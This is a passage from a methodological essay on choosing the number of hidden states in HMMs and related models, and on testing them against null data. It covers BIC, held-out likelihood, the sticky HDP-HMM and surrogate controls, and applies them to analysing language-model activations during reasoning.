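ICL did much better, but partly because the two states were so different. It favours models whose states overlap little, and it did much worse than BIC in two further simulations that Pohle and colleagues built with overlapping states. That bias also makes ICL an awkward choice for testing whether a network has distinct states.

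*Penalized estimation in high-dimensional hidden Markov models with state-specific graphical models* (2012) found that estimates of the number of states stayed accurate when the data included light-tailed contamination but became inaccurate when the tails were heavier. *Determine the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models via Marginal Likelihood* says that choosing the number of states has no satisfactory solution, especially for Gaussian HMMs whose states have different covariances, which are a common choice for activation vectors. It proposes a score that averages the likelihood over all parameter values and state paths, and that converges on the true number as the data grow. The score should help when a true number exists, which is not the case for a process without discrete states.

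Pohle and colleagues doubt that any automatic rule will work reliably. They advise researchers to choose a plausible range for the number of states in advance, inspect each fitted model closely, and use residuals to find what the smaller models miss. For the muskox, the residuals showed a daily rhythm that none of the models captured. They recommend consulting BIC only after these steps, and weighing it alongside the purpose of the study and expert knowledge. If the residuals show that the problem is one state's distribution, using a more flexible distribution is better than adding a state.

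This advice is sensible for animal movement, where biologists already expect states such as resting, feeding and travelling. It is harder to follow for language models, because nobody has observed a network enough to know that it should have three or four policies. "Expert knowledge" may then mean preferring whichever $K$ gives states with recognisable names.

### Held-out likelihood

An alternative is to fit models with different numbers of states to part of the data and measure how well each predicts the rest. *Selecting Hidden Markov Model State Number with Cross-Validated Likelihood* (Celeux and Durand, 2008) recommends this partly because it does not require the true process to be among the candidate models.

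Prediction on held-out data can keep improving long after the added states have stopped corresponding to anything discrete in the activations. Testing on held-out data exposes overfitting because the accidental patterns in the training data don't recur there. But a heavy tail or a smooth drift is present in both sets, so a state added to compensate for it improves prediction on both. For example, dividing a uniformly distributed quantity into $K$ equal bins leaves $1/K^2$ of its variance unexplained in training and held-out data alike.

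The improvement eventually stops because estimating more parameters adds error. In standard theory, estimating $p$ parameters from $n$ observations reduces the expected log-likelihood of each new observation by about $p/2n$ nats. A split that truly improves prediction by 0.01 nats per observation and adds 10 parameters therefore starts to improve held-out likelihood at about 500 training observations, while BIC requires several thousand to favor it. Held-out likelihood is thus more permissive than BIC. This is appropriate for forecasting but a drawback for counting states.

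Brinkman and colleagues report that with recordings of neurons, the likelihood of the test data often keeps rising as states are added. They describe these large models as overfitted. But if the test data were properly separate, the rise may mean that the extra states compensate for differences between real neurons and the model. Researchers have responded by fixing the number of states in advance from knowledge of the task, using BIC with an upper limit, or discarding brief states during decoding. All three give a manageable number of states, but that number then depends partly on the researcher's rule.

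A single long recording is also hard to split into training and test data because neighbouring readings are not independent, a problem Celeux and Durand address. If a researcher trains on the odd-numbered steps and tests on the even-numbered ones, every test reading sits between two training readings, so a state that matches one passing episode in the training data will match it in the test data too. This is easier to avoid with language models, because the researcher can generate many texts and hold out whole problems. All answers to the same problem should stay on the same side of the split, and any encoder should be trained only on the training side.

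According to Pohle and colleagues, cross-validation did not seem to find an adequate number of states any better than BIC in Celeux and Durand's simulations.

### Testing one regime against two

A researcher might first want to test whether there is more than one regime. The chi-squared distribution normally used in a likelihood-ratio test is wrong for this comparison. The test doubles the larger model's gain in log-likelihood over the simpler model, and the distribution is supposed to describe how large that value would be by chance.

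If the data have only one regime, a two-regime model can describe them either by giving both regimes the same rule, which leaves the switching probabilities arbitrary, or by never entering the second regime, which leaves the second rule arbitrary. The chi-squared result depends on the estimates settling around a single true value, but here infinitely many values fit equally well. Fitting also involves a search through all possible second regimes, which can find one that matches a chance pattern. If that search were equivalent to 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 64% (since $1-0.95^{20}=0.64$).

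The economist Bruce Hansen addressed this problem for regime-switching models in 1992 with a test that uses a bound for the distribution, and so requires stronger evidence of a second regime than an exact test would. Later tests generally obtain the distribution by simulation. In the simplest version, the researcher generates many artificial series from the fitted one-regime model, fits one and two regimes to each, and counts how often the second regime improves the fit by at least as much as it does in the real data.

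Even a correct test can reject only the specific one-regime model used as its null hypothesis. Data from a single linear rule with heavy-tailed noise, or from a single slightly curved rule, could also lead to rejection.

### Clone states

When $K$ is too large, the fitted persistence can also become arbitrary. Near-copies of one state can alternate rapidly, as Li and La Camera found in taste cortex. Harrasse and colleagues prove a general version of this result for switching models in their Theorem C.4.

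They start with a true model that has $K^*$ regimes and replace one of them, regime $r$, with two or more clones. Each clone has exactly the same rule for moving the activations. The probability of entering regime $r$ is shared among the clones with weights $\alpha_\ell$, and every clone has the same probability of leaving for each other regime. While the system remains in regime $r$, a second transition matrix $Q$ determines how it moves between the clones. Nothing about the observations changes, because an observer who merged the clones would recover the original chain. But the probability of keeping the same label falls by

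$$\pi_r\,\Pi_{rr}\,(1-\bar\delta),\qquad \bar\delta=\sum_\ell\alpha_\ell Q_{\ell\ell},$$

where $\pi_r$ is the fraction of time spent in regime $r$, $\Pi_{rr}$ is its self-transition probability, and $\bar\delta$ is the average probability of staying with the same clone while the regime lasts.

For example, take three equally common regimes, each with a self-transition probability of 0.85, and split one into two equal clones. If the system picks a clone at random at every step, $\bar\delta$ is 0.5 and $p_{\text{stay}}$ falls from 0.85 to 0.71. If the clones nearly always alternate, $p_{\text{stay}}$ falls to about 0.57, and if they hardly ever alternate, it remains close to 0.85. All these models fit the data equally well, so persistence is not identified once $K$ exceeds the true number of states.

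Harrasse and colleagues add that no likelihood-based criterion can distinguish the cloned model from the true one. This is true of the likelihood alone, but BIC also penalizes parameters and would favour the smaller model over one with exact clones. In real data, however, extra states are seldom exact clones. They usually also improve the fit, so BIC may still select the larger model.

Even a weak transition prior can decide the result where the likelihood is flat. Pseudo-counts that barely affect a well-determined transition matrix may still select among the clone solutions, and extra weight on the diagonal would select those with long phases. Testing sensitivity to the prior at a small $K$ therefore doesn't show that the prior is harmless at a larger $K$.

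Harrasse and colleagues also use the theorem to explain a sharp fall in persistence, which they call a cliff, when $K$ exceeds the true number of states. The theorem shows that low-persistence solutions become available at that point, but not that the fitting algorithm will select them. Falling persistence also does not imply that there is a true number of states. An AR(1) process with $\varphi=0.9$ has no discrete states, but if we divide it into equally common bands, $p_{\text{stay}}$ falls from 0.86 with two bands to 0.74 with three and 0.65 with four, because narrower bands are easier to leave. A sudden drop after a flat stretch would be more informative than a steady decline.

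### The range of candidates

Whatever score researchers use, they can only select a number of states from those they tried. In *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity*, Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016) tried 10 to 20 states for spontaneous activity, as in their 2015 study, and 10 to 40 for activity evoked by tastes. They based these ranges on earlier studies and on extensive exploration. They fitted each number of states from five random starts and again kept the model with the largest likelihood.

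The procedure Mazzucato and colleagues describe had no penalty for extra states. A model with more states can always match the likelihood of a smaller one, so the largest likelihood should tend to occur near the top of the range, which was 20 states for spontaneous activity and 40 for evoked activity, unless the algorithm gets stuck at a poor solution. Comparing the raw number of states in the two conditions would then mostly compare these limits. They based their main result on dimensionality measured from the covariance of firing rates, not on the number of states.

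The lower limit also matters, because a search that starts at two states cannot return one. The simulations by Pohle and colleagues had this restriction. When the chosen number is at the edge of the range, as it was for the muskox, it shows only that the score was still improving when the search stopped.

### What to report

Reporting only the chosen $K$ hides how the fit changes with $K$, so it is better to publish the whole curve, starting at $K = 1$, with both BIC and held-out likelihood. The muskox curve had large early improvements and no minimum, which a reader would not learn from "BIC selected five states". The curve also reveals failures of the fitting algorithm. The best possible training likelihood cannot fall as states are added, so a dip in the training likelihood means that some fits did not reach it. Pohle and colleagues used 150 random starts per model in their simulations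 and 50 for the muskox.

Fits from different starting points can also reach almost the same likelihood with different states. To check for this, a researcher can fit the model from several seeds, and separately to two halves of the texts, then decode the same new texts with each version and measure how often the labels agree. The states are numbered arbitrarily, so the labels must be matched before they are compared. Harrasse and colleagues match the states of models of different data sets by finding the relabelling that makes the two transition matrices most alike. They score the similarity as $1 - \lVert A - B \rVert_F / \sqrt{2K}$, where $A$ and $B$ are the matched transition matrices and $\lVert A - B \rVert_F$ is the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries.

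Such scores need a baseline. For example, suppose two four-state chains each stay in their current state with probability 0.8 at every step. When the first chain leaves a given state, it always moves to the same successor, while the second moves to any of the other three states with equal probability. The orders in which they visit states have little in common, yet the chains score 0.88 because most of the probability in both transition matrices is on the diagonal. Comparing only the transitions that leave a state would avoid this.

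Poor agreement between seeds or halves of the data is a good reason to doubt the states, but good agreement is weaker evidence for them than it seems, because a continuous quantity can be divided the same way every time. For example, if two large samples of a Gaussian quantity are each cut into three equal-sized groups, both will have boundaries near 0.43 standard deviations either side of the mean.

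If several models remain reasonable, Pohle and colleagues recommend reporting all of them. The researcher can then check each main conclusion at every plausible $K$. Harrasse and colleagues partly do this by fixing $K$ at five for both networks in some of their comparisons. This removes differences in the chosen number, but a result at five might still fail at three or eight. Claims that one network's phases last longer than another's, or that a particular state appears just before the final answer, can hold at every plausible $K$. A claim that the network has exactly five policies needs evidence from outside the curve.

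## Nonparametric models and the sticky HDP-HMM

Bayesian nonparametric models avoid the need to choose $K$ by allowing an unlimited number of states and inferring how many a recording uses. The best-known one for sequences is the hierarchical Dirichlet process HMM (HDP-HMM). The number of states it infers still depends on the priors, the assumed distribution of readings within a state and possibly the length of the recording, although people who fit it often write that the model "learned" the number.

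The sticky HDP-HMM adds a parameter for persistence. Fox, Sudderth and colleagues (2011) developed it in *A sticky HDP-HMM with application to speaker diarization* to work out who is speaking when in a recorded meeting, without knowing how many people are present.

### Building the model

The starting point is the Dirichlet process, a probability distribution over infinite lists of weights. To draw a list, imagine breaking a stick of length 1. The first piece is a random fraction $v_1$ of the stick, the second is a random fraction $v_2$ of what remains, and so on:

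$$v_k\sim\text{Beta}(1,\gamma),\qquad \beta_k=v_k\prod_{\ell<k}(1-v_\ell).$$

The length $\beta_k$ is the overall weight of state $k$, and each state has its own distribution of readings. A larger concentration parameter $\gamma$ spreads the weight more thinly across states. The first three weights average 0.50, 0.25 and 0.125 with $\gamma=1$, and 0.20, 0.16 and 0.13 with $\gamma=4$.

If each reading's state is drawn independently using these weights, a new reading belongs to a state that already has $n_k$ of the previous $N$ readings with probability $n_k/(N+\gamma)$, and to a new state with probability $\gamma/(N+\gamma)$. The expected number of states under the prior is the sum of these new-state probabilities over all readings. For $\gamma=1$, it is 5.2 after 100 readings, 7.5 after 1,000 and 9.8 after 10,000, regardless of the readings' values.

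An HMM needs one such list for each row of its transition matrix. If each row drew its own states independently from a continuous distribution, no two rows would have a state in common. The hierarchical Dirichlet process therefore draws one shared list $\beta$ first and then draws each row $\pi_j$ as a variation on it:

$$\pi_j\sim\text{DP}(\alpha,\beta).$$

The mean of $\pi_{jk}$ is $\beta_k$, and a larger $\alpha$ keeps the rows closer to $\beta$ and therefore to each other.

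This prior gives staying in state $j$ the same mean probability, $\beta_j$, as moving to $j$ from anywhere else. A state with $\beta_j=0.1$ should then last about 1.1 steps. The sticky version adds an amount $\kappa$ to the weight on staying:

$$\pi_j\sim\text{DP}\!\left(\alpha+\kappa,\ \frac{\alpha\beta+\kappa\delta_j}{\alpha+\kappa}\right),\qquad E[\pi_{jj}]=\frac{\alpha\beta_j+\kappa}{\alpha+\kappa},$$

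where $\delta_j$ puts all its weight on state $j$. Setting $\kappa$ to zero recovers the plain model.

With $\alpha=10$, $\beta_j=0.1$ and $\kappa=90$, the mean probability of staying is $(1+90)/100=0.91$, which corresponds to a phase of 11 steps. Raising $\kappa$ to 990 gives $(1+990)/1000=0.991$, or 111 steps. (Averaging the phase length itself over the prior gives higher values, 12 and 125 steps, because the occasional very persistent row has extremely long phases.) When $\kappa$ is large, multiplying it by ten makes the expected phase about ten times as long.

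Like other pseudo-counts, $\kappa$ matters less in a longer recording. Suppose again that a state has 1,000 recorded transitions, 600 of them to itself. Adding the prior weights gives a self-transition probability of $691/1100=0.63$ for $\kappa=90$ and $1591/2000=0.80$ for $\kappa=990$. The average phase lasts 2.7 or 4.9 steps, respectively, compared with 2.5 from the counts alone. These figures are for fixed state labels, and refitting would usually lengthen the phases further.

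### Redundant states in the plain model

Fox and colleagues explain why the plain HDP-HMM tends to produce too many states. A person makes many different sounds when speaking, and a model can describe them well by giving each sound its own state and switching rapidly between those states. The plain prior does little to discourage this. The pattern also reinforces itself, because each transition already in the fitted sequence makes further transitions of the same kind more probable.

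The simulated sequence had five states, a self-transition probability of 0.98 and 20 possible readings. The models were fitted to it by Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly redraws some of the unknowns given the others. After 30,000 rounds, the sampler for the plain model still drew state sequences that alternated rapidly between redundant states, whereas such sequences had negligible probability under the sticky model. The sticky model also predicted new sequences better, so the extra states did not improve forecasting in this case.

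Stickiness does not always force states to persist. Fox and colleagues also simulated four states, each with a self-transition probability of only 0.4. They inferred $\kappa$'s share of the total $\alpha+\kappa$ from the data, under a prior with mean 0.91. The inferred share fell close to the true self-transition probability, and the sticky model recovered the states as quickly as the plain one, though with more variable results. Fixing $\kappa$ at a high value removes this protection against forced persistence.

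In another simulation, five states each produced readings from a mixture of one to ten Gaussians. The same process has an exactly equivalent description with up to 50 states, each with a single Gaussian. Fox and colleagues say that the high self-transition probability distinguishes the five-state description from the larger one. The count of five therefore depends on deciding beforehand that states last. That assumption is clearly right for speakers. But a language model might alternate between two kinds of activation vector throughout one stretch of reasoning, and it is much less obvious whether to count that as one state or two.

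### The meeting recordings

Fox and colleagues tested the models on 21 meetings from a standard benchmark, most with four to six speakers. The diarization error rate is roughly the percentage of time that a method assigns to the wrong speaker or misclassifies as speech or silence.

| Model | One Gaussian per speaker | Flexible mixture per speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Plain HDP-HMM | 36.9% | 23.9% |
| Sticky HDP-HMM | 35.0% | 19.0% |

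Running the sampler for longer on one difficult meeting lowered the sticky model's error rate from 19.0% to 17.8%. The best system in the 2007 competition had an error rate of 18.4%, and the audio preprocessing made error rates below 10.6% impossible. Stickiness helped, but changing the distribution used to model the readings helped much more. With one Gaussian per speaker, adding stickiness reduced the error rate by only about two percentage points.

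The plain model almost always had the higher likelihood because its extra states let it follow the audio more closely, but its labels were worse. Fox and colleagues therefore chose the sampled label sequence that differed least, on average, from the others, rather than choosing by likelihood.

The prior for the meetings gave $\kappa/(\alpha+\kappa)$ a mean of 0.99, which implies phases of about 100 steps. Real speaking turns were far shorter, with roughly geometric lengths averaging 10 quarter-second blocks. This mismatch probably did little harm because $\alpha+\kappa$ averaged only 6, so the transition counts outweighed the prior in any state with hundreds of transitions.

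The prior could still discourage redundant states. If there are 6 pseudo-counts in total and $\kappa$ assigns 99% of them to self-transitions, only 0.06 remain for transitions drawn from the shared list, compared with 6 if $\kappa$ is zero. This makes a first move from one state to any particular other state about 100 times less probable. A prior that barely changes the self-transition probabilities can therefore change how many states a fit uses.

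Fox and colleagues also averaged the audio features over quarter-second blocks and imposed a minimum speaking time of half a second. They explain that finer features could lead the model to pick out changes within one person's speech. These choices had good independent support, since people take turns in meetings and seldom speak for less than half a second. Fox and colleagues could also check the result against human labels.

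### Separating persistence from the other transitions

The sticky model uses two parameters to control three properties. The ratio $\kappa/(\alpha+\kappa)$ sets the average persistence of the states. The total $\alpha+\kappa$ sets both how similar the states are in persistence and how similar their transitions to other states are. Zhou, Gao and Paninski (2020), in *Disentangled Sticky Hierarchical Dirichlet Process Hidden Markov Model*, give the example of a meeting where some people talk at length and others briefly, but anyone may speak next. Modeling the differences in persistence requires a small total, but modeling the identical pattern of transitions between speakers requires a large one.

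Their model gives each state its own persistence $\kappa_j$ and draws the other transitions separately:

$$\kappa_j\sim\text{Beta}(\rho_1,\rho_2),\qquad \pi_j=\kappa_j\delta_j+(1-\kappa_j)\bar\pi_j,\qquad \bar\pi_j\sim\text{DP}(\alpha,\beta).$$

At each step the sequence stays in state $j$ with probability $\kappa_j$, and otherwise draws its next state, which can again be $j$, from $\bar\pi_j$. Zhou and colleagues prove that the ordinary sticky model is the special case $\rho_1=\kappa$, $\rho_2=\alpha$.

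The extra freedom matters for a claim such as "the planning state lasts longer than the checking state". A sticky prior with a large total favors similar durations for the two states. A small total lets the durations differ, but it also lets the states' destinations vary widely. In simulations designed to show these limitations, with ten data sets for each design, the separated model recovered the states and predicted new data better than the sticky one. The two performed similarly on recordings from a rat's hippocampus. The inferred states correlated with the rat's location in an open box, so a model with an unlimited number of states again divided continuous space into parts.

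On video of a mouse, the separated model predicted held-out frames much better than the sticky model, and it used 22 states. Zhou and colleagues had set an upper limit of 40 states and started the fit from the labels of an ordinary 32-state model. They had also chosen a prior for $\gamma$ that avoided large values, because these "will generate too many states". The count of 22 may still be right, but these choices could have influenced it, so it should be checked under other starting points and priors before being treated as a fact about the mouse.

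### Whether the count is reliable

Mathematicians have studied inference of the number of components most closely in mixture models, where each observation's component is drawn independently. The basic requirement is consistency, meaning that the posterior probability of the true number approaches 1 as data accumulate.

In *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, Miller and Harrison (2013) consider data from one standard normal distribution, modeled with a Dirichlet process mixture of normals that have the correct variance. Even in this case, which is perhaps the easiest, the posterior probability that there is one cluster goes to 0 as the sample size grows.

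*Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) extended the inconsistency to many other mixtures, including multivariate Gaussians. In the paper, components are the distributions in the model, and clusters are the groups of readings assigned to them. A Dirichlet process mixture always has infinitely many components, so researchers report the number of clusters. Miller and Harrison proved that if the concentration parameter is fixed, the posterior probability that the number of clusters equals the true number of components does not approach 1 as the amount of data grows.

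The trouble arises because the prior does not discourage an extra cluster containing a single reading. With a concentration of 1 and $n$ readings, the prior probability that all of them form one cluster is $1/n$. The prior probability that $n-1$ form one cluster and the remaining reading forms its own is $1/(n-1)$, because any of the $n$ readings could be the one on its own. These probabilities are nearly equal for 1,000 readings, and also for a million. The data would therefore have to rule out the single-reading cluster, and Miller and Harrison show that the data's evidence against it is not strong enough.

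The surplus clusters are typically tiny, so many researchers ignore them. Fox and colleagues counted only states with more than 1% of the time steps in one of their comparisons. Miller and Harrison left open whether such pruning can give a consistent count. They stress that Dirichlet process mixtures are excellent for estimating the overall distribution of the data, but regard using them to count components as a misuse.

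Most researchers put a prior on the concentration parameter instead of fixing it. Miller and Harrison conjectured that inconsistency could still occur. In *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures*, Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022) found settings in which such a prior restores consistency where a fixed value fails. As the data accumulate, the inferred concentration shrinks towards zero, which makes new clusters less and less likely.

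Their general theorem requires components that do not overlap and are zero outside a bounded range, such as uniform or truncated Gaussian distributions. This excludes ordinary Gaussians, which extend without limit. The prior must also favour small concentrations strongly enough. In a worked example with uniform components, a gamma prior qualifies if its rate is at least 38, which for the simplest such prior means an average concentration below 0.03. Zhou and colleagues used a rate of 1 for $\gamma$, the corresponding parameter in their HMM. A lower rate may also work in that example, since the proof shows only that a high rate is sufficient, but the result gives little direct support to HMMs fitted with the usual priors.

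A more obvious remedy is to use a finite mixture with a prior on the number of components. If the assumed family of component distributions is exactly right, the posterior concentrates on the true number as the data grow. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, proved that if the family is even slightly wrong, then under mild conditions the posterior probability of any given finite number of components goes to 0.

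The proof relies on the posterior concentrating on mixtures ever closer to the true distribution as data are added. If the components are Gaussian, for example, but the true distribution is not a finite mixture of Gaussians, then mixtures with any fixed maximum number of components cannot come arbitrarily close to it, so the number of components must keep growing. If the researcher imposes an upper limit on that number, the posterior typically concentrates at the limit. Cai and colleagues found in gene-expression data that the posterior was narrow at each sample size but moved to higher numbers of components as they added data. A narrow posterior around five states therefore doesn't guarantee that a longer recording would also give five.

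These theorems all assume independent readings, so they do not automatically apply to an HDP-HMM. The single-reading argument would certainly need changes, because giving one time step its own state also requires a transition into that state and another out of it, and stickiness makes both less probable. The argument about wrong distributions seems more likely to apply, since a heavy tail was enough to make BIC add a state in the HMM simulations by Pohle and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues suggest replacing the HDP with a finite-mixture prior, which they expect to give better estimates of the number of states. That may help with surplus clusters, but Cai and colleagues' result gives little reason to expect it to help when the model assumes the wrong distribution of readings.

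The model also assumes that states exist. Schweiger and colleagues, who used a different type of nonparametric HMM that divided a single well into several states, call learning the number of states "a double-edged sword". It is therefore fair to report that the model used 22 states, given these priors and this distribution of readings, but not that it learned that there are 22 states.

Samplers for these models commonly truncate the infinite list of states, which puts an upper limit on the count. As with BIC, a count at that limit means little. Fox and colleagues allowed 15 speakers per meeting, and the sampler always used far fewer. Refitting with a higher limit, and with half the recording, would show whether the limit or the amount of data determines the count.

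### Setting κ to a target duration

In studies of animal behaviour, for example, MoSeq (Motion Sequencing) divides depth video of a mouse into "syllables" such as rears, turns and pauses. Weinreb, Pearl and colleagues (2024) explain in *Keypoint-MoSeq* that the user sets the timescale through the stickiness parameter. For mice, researchers choose a value to capture the sudden changes in movement that occur at intervals of up to about a second.

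Syllable duration is therefore partly an input. *Machine learning reveals prominent spontaneous behavioral changes and treatment efficacy*, a study of mouse models of Alzheimer's disease, set $\kappa$ to 10,000 so that the syllables would be about as long as those from another method, VAME. This is sensible for comparing the content of the two sets of syllables, but the match in length can't then count as agreement between the methods.

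The same $\kappa$ also lengthens rare syllables more than common ones. Suppose 90% of the transitions from a syllable lead back to itself, so it lasts 10 frames on average. If it has 20,000 recorded transitions, adding 10,000 pseudo-counts for staying raises the probability of staying to $28{,}000/30{,}000=0.933$, or 15 frames. If it has only 2,000, the probability rises to $11{,}800/12{,}000=0.983$, or 60 frames. These calculations ignore the much smaller contribution of $\alpha$ and keep the labels fixed. A value tuned on one recording may therefore give different durations on a longer one. For network activations, it would be informative to plot phase length against $\kappa$, together with the length expected under the prior alone.

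### Jitter mistaken for transitions

Despite its stickiness, MoSeq switched states too often when researchers applied it to a different type of data. Many laboratories track keypoints, such as the ears and points along the spine, in ordinary video. When Weinreb and colleagues applied MoSeq to eight keypoints on a mouse, it produced implausibly brief syllables, and many of the transitions coincided with tracking errors.

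Tracked points jitter even when the animal is still. To confirm that this was an artefact, Weinreb and colleagues filmed the same body part with several cameras. The overall trajectories were almost identical, but the rapid fluctuations were uncorrelated between cameras. MoSeq treated each keypoint as an exact position on the animal, so it could model a sudden jump only as movement.

Smoothing the keypoints first with a low-pass filter removed rapid fluctuations but also blurred the true transitions, and two other kinds of smoothing brought no improvement. Weinreb and colleagues instead changed the observation model. Keypoint-MoSeq is a switching linear dynamical system in which the syllable governs a hidden pose, and the keypoints are noisy readings of that pose. If one keypoint jumps while the others stay put, the model can treat the jump as noise without changing the syllable.

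The new syllables had a median duration of about 400 milliseconds, and their boundaries agreed better with those from depth video. Since the user sets the timescale, the boundaries are better evidence than the durations. Sensors on the animals' heads, whose data were not used in the fit, recorded sudden changes in acceleration and orientation at the transitions. The boundaries from three other methods matched these changes less well or not at all, although all four methods captured the coarse features of movement equally well. The sensor data support the timing of the transitions but do not establish that 25 is the right number of syllables, and different random seeds gave slightly different segmentations.

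Activations have no equivalent of camera jitter, but a comma or an unusual word may move a vector sharply for one token, and an HMM could assign a brief state there. A noise term or a large $\kappa$ would absorb the jump. However, the jump really occurred in the network, so no independent measurement could show that it is an artefact. A researcher who treats it as noise is choosing to study slower changes and has to justify that choice.

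Weinreb and colleagues also fitted Keypoint-MoSeq to synthetic keypoint data with no division into blocks, and the fits did not produce distinct syllables. This is good evidence that the differences between syllables in the real data do not come from the model alone. It does not show how much of the syllables' duration comes from $\kappa$. Determining that would require comparing durations in the real and synthetic data at the same setting of $\kappa$.

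## Null data: what each control can and cannot rule out

Null data lack the property a researcher hopes to find. Weinreb and colleagues' synthetic keypoints, for example, had no division into blocks. If the real recording gives a stronger result than the null data, this rules out only the explanation that the null data represent, which is often narrower than it seems.

The table lists six common controls. A channel is one entry of the activation vector, followed over time.

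| Control | What it preserves | What it destroys | Explanation it can reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling time steps | The set of vectors, including any clusters | All order in time | The vectors come in no particular order |
| Shifting each channel in time separately | Each channel's values and persistence | Coordination between channels | The channels vary independently |
| Phase-randomised surrogates | Correlations within and between channels, at every time lag | Clusters, sudden jumps, heavy tails | The series is Gaussian noise with these correlations |
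| Data simulated from a single fitted linear model | The correlations that the model captures | Clusters, jumps, and any dependence the model leaves out | One linear rule with Gaussian noise produced the series |
| The same network untrained | The text and the architecture | Everything the network learned | The text and the architecture are enough |
| The same text with another network's activations | The text and its layout | Whatever is specific to the first network | Any network reading this text would show the feature |

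Smooth drifts, oscillations, gradual trends and heavy-tailed noise all lack discrete states, and no single control covers all of them, so the last column does not include "The network has no discrete states".

### Shuffling and shifting

Shuffling the time steps is the easiest control to run, and researchers who study language-model reasoning use it too. Its main weakness is that a process without discrete states can easily pass it. For example, the sign of an AR(1) process with $\varphi=0.9$ stays the same from one step to the next with probability $p_{\text{stay}}=0.86$, and shuffling lowers this to 0.50. With 1,000 steps, the standard error of the shuffled value is about 0.016, so the original is more than 20 standard errors above it. This result rules out a lack of temporal order, but it does not establish discrete states, because a smooth drift also has temporal order.

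Shuffling the order of the vectors can't test for clusters, because the shuffled data contain the same vectors. Any method that ignores order, such as k-means, will find the same clusters before and after shuffling.

A researcher shifts each channel in time by a different random amount and wraps its end round to its beginning. In a brain recording where each channel is a neuron, every neuron stays as persistent as before, but the neurons no longer change together. This is a reasonable test of whether the neurons act as a group, but it can't show that the group has discrete states, because a shared drift also makes channels change together. Suppose two channels are copies of one AR(1) process with $\varphi=0.9$, and the label at each step is the pair of signs. The label persists from one step to the next with probability 0.856. After the shift, it persists only if two unrelated signs both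 stay the same, which has probability $0.856^2=0.73$. The process therefore passes this control even though it drifts continuously and has no discrete states.

With activation vectors, the effect of shifting also depends on whether the researcher shifts the channels before or after compressing the vectors. Principal component analysis, a common compression method, produces channels that are uncorrelated with each other at the same time step. Shifting these channels therefore leaves their covariance almost unchanged and removes only subtler kinds of dependence.

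### Surrogates that keep the correlations

Phase randomisation creates null data that drift as much as the original. The Fourier transform represents a series as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude and a phase (the wave's starting point). The researcher keeps the amplitudes, adds a random amount to each phase, and sums the waves again. *The backbone network of dynamic functional connectivity* describes the procedure for brain scans. Adding the same random amount to every channel's phase at a given frequency also preserves the correlations between channels.

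Phase randomization preserves the correlation at every time lag, because the amplitudes determine it. But a sudden jump requires many waves to line up at one moment, and random phases destroy that alignment. For the noise-free signal that switches between +1 and −1 with probability 0.1, the surrogates are roughly Gaussian with the same correlation between neighbours, so $p_{\text{stay}}$ falls from 0.90 to about 0.80. For an AR(1) process, $p_{\text{stay}}$ would be about the same before and after randomization. Unlike shuffling, this control can therefore distinguish the switching signal from an AR(1) process.

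Other processes without states can still fail to match their surrogates. Suppose we cube every value of the AR(1) process with $\varphi=0.9$. The signs don't change, so $p_{\text{stay}}$ is still 0.86. But cubing stretches the large values and lowers the correlation between neighbours to $0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.9^3=0.83$. The surrogates keep this lower correlation, so their $p_{\text{stay}}$ is 0.81. With a few thousand steps, the test would probably reject the null, solely because of the heavy tails. Some versions of the method also restore the original distribution of values, which would solve this problem.

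The other way to preserve correlations is to fit a linear model and simulate from it. The model predicts each vector from the previous $p$ vectors:

$$x_t=\sum_{l=1}^{p}A_l\,x_{t-l}+\epsilon_t,$$

where the matrices $A_l$ hold the fitted coefficients and $\epsilon_t$ is Gaussian noise. In *The backbone network of dynamic functional connectivity*, each simulated series starts from $p$ successive points of the real data, and the model generates the rest.

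The result of this control depends heavily on $p$. Consider a drift with an AR(1) coefficient of 0.95, measured with noise whose variance equals the drift's. The correlation between neighbouring readings is 0.475. A model with $p=1$ predicts a correlation of $0.475^5=0.02$ between readings five steps apart, while the true value is $0.5\times0.95^5=0.39$. An HMM would probably find much longer phases in the real readings than in the simulated ones. The researcher would then reject the null because the linear model was too simple, even though the process only drifts.

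Using several nulls of increasing strength helps locate the source of a difference. *Surrogate data analyses of the energy landscape analysis of resting-state brain activity* does this for a method that describes brain scans as movement between discrete states. One of its null models keeps only the covariance between brain regions, while another adds dependence on the previous time point. If a result differs from the first null but not the second, short-term persistence is enough to explain it.

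All these surrogates are stationary, meaning that their statistical properties stay the same over time. If a language model's answers all move gradually from restating a problem to solving it, the activations may have a trend that the surrogates lack. The readout model could split that trend into an "early" state and a "late" one, and the result would beat the surrogates even though no discrete change took place.

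### The simulation test

A stronger procedure compares the reported result with the best available explanation that has no states:

1. Choose the statistic in advance, such as $p_{\text{stay}}$ or the sharpness of the transitions.
2. Fit the best model without discrete states. For a linear model, this means choosing $p$ by how well it predicts held-out data, and including position in the text if the activations have a trend.
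3. Simulate 199 datasets from that model, each with the same number of sequences as the real data and the same sequence lengths.
4. Run the whole pipeline on every dataset, including dimension reduction, smoothing, the choice of $K$, the random restarts and the decoding.
5. Count the simulated datasets whose statistic is at least as large as the real one. If there are $b$ of them, the p-value is $(1+b)/200$.

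*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the general formula for the p-value, $(1+b)/(B+1)$, where $B$ is the number of simulations and $b$ is the number whose statistic is at least as large as the real dataset's. The added 1 counts the real dataset. If the model without states were true, the real dataset would be one more draw from it. With 199 simulations, each of the 200 datasets would then be equally likely to have the largest statistic, so the p-value can never be smaller than 1/200, or 0.005. With 19 simulations, the smallest possible value is 0.05. The formula is valid for any number of simulations from a fixed null model, but it becomes approximate when the researcher estimates the model's coefficients from the same data.

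The null sequences have to be the same lengths as the real ones because a phase can't last longer than the text it occurs in, and because BIC tends to choose more states when there are more data.

Rerunning the whole pipeline matters because each choice in it can select a chance pattern. Suppose a researcher labels 100 steps of white noise by the sign of each of 50 independent components and reports the most persistent one. Its $p_{\text{stay}}$ will be about 0.61 on average. That value looks significant when compared with a single simulated component, with a p-value near 0.01. It is typical if the researcher also picks the most persistent of 50 components in every simulated dataset.

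The same applies to layers. Testing 24 layers separately with a Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.05/24, or about 0.002, and 199 simulations cannot produce one that small. It is better to simulate all the layers together, record the largest statistic across layers in each simulated dataset, and compare the largest statistic from the real data with those maxima.

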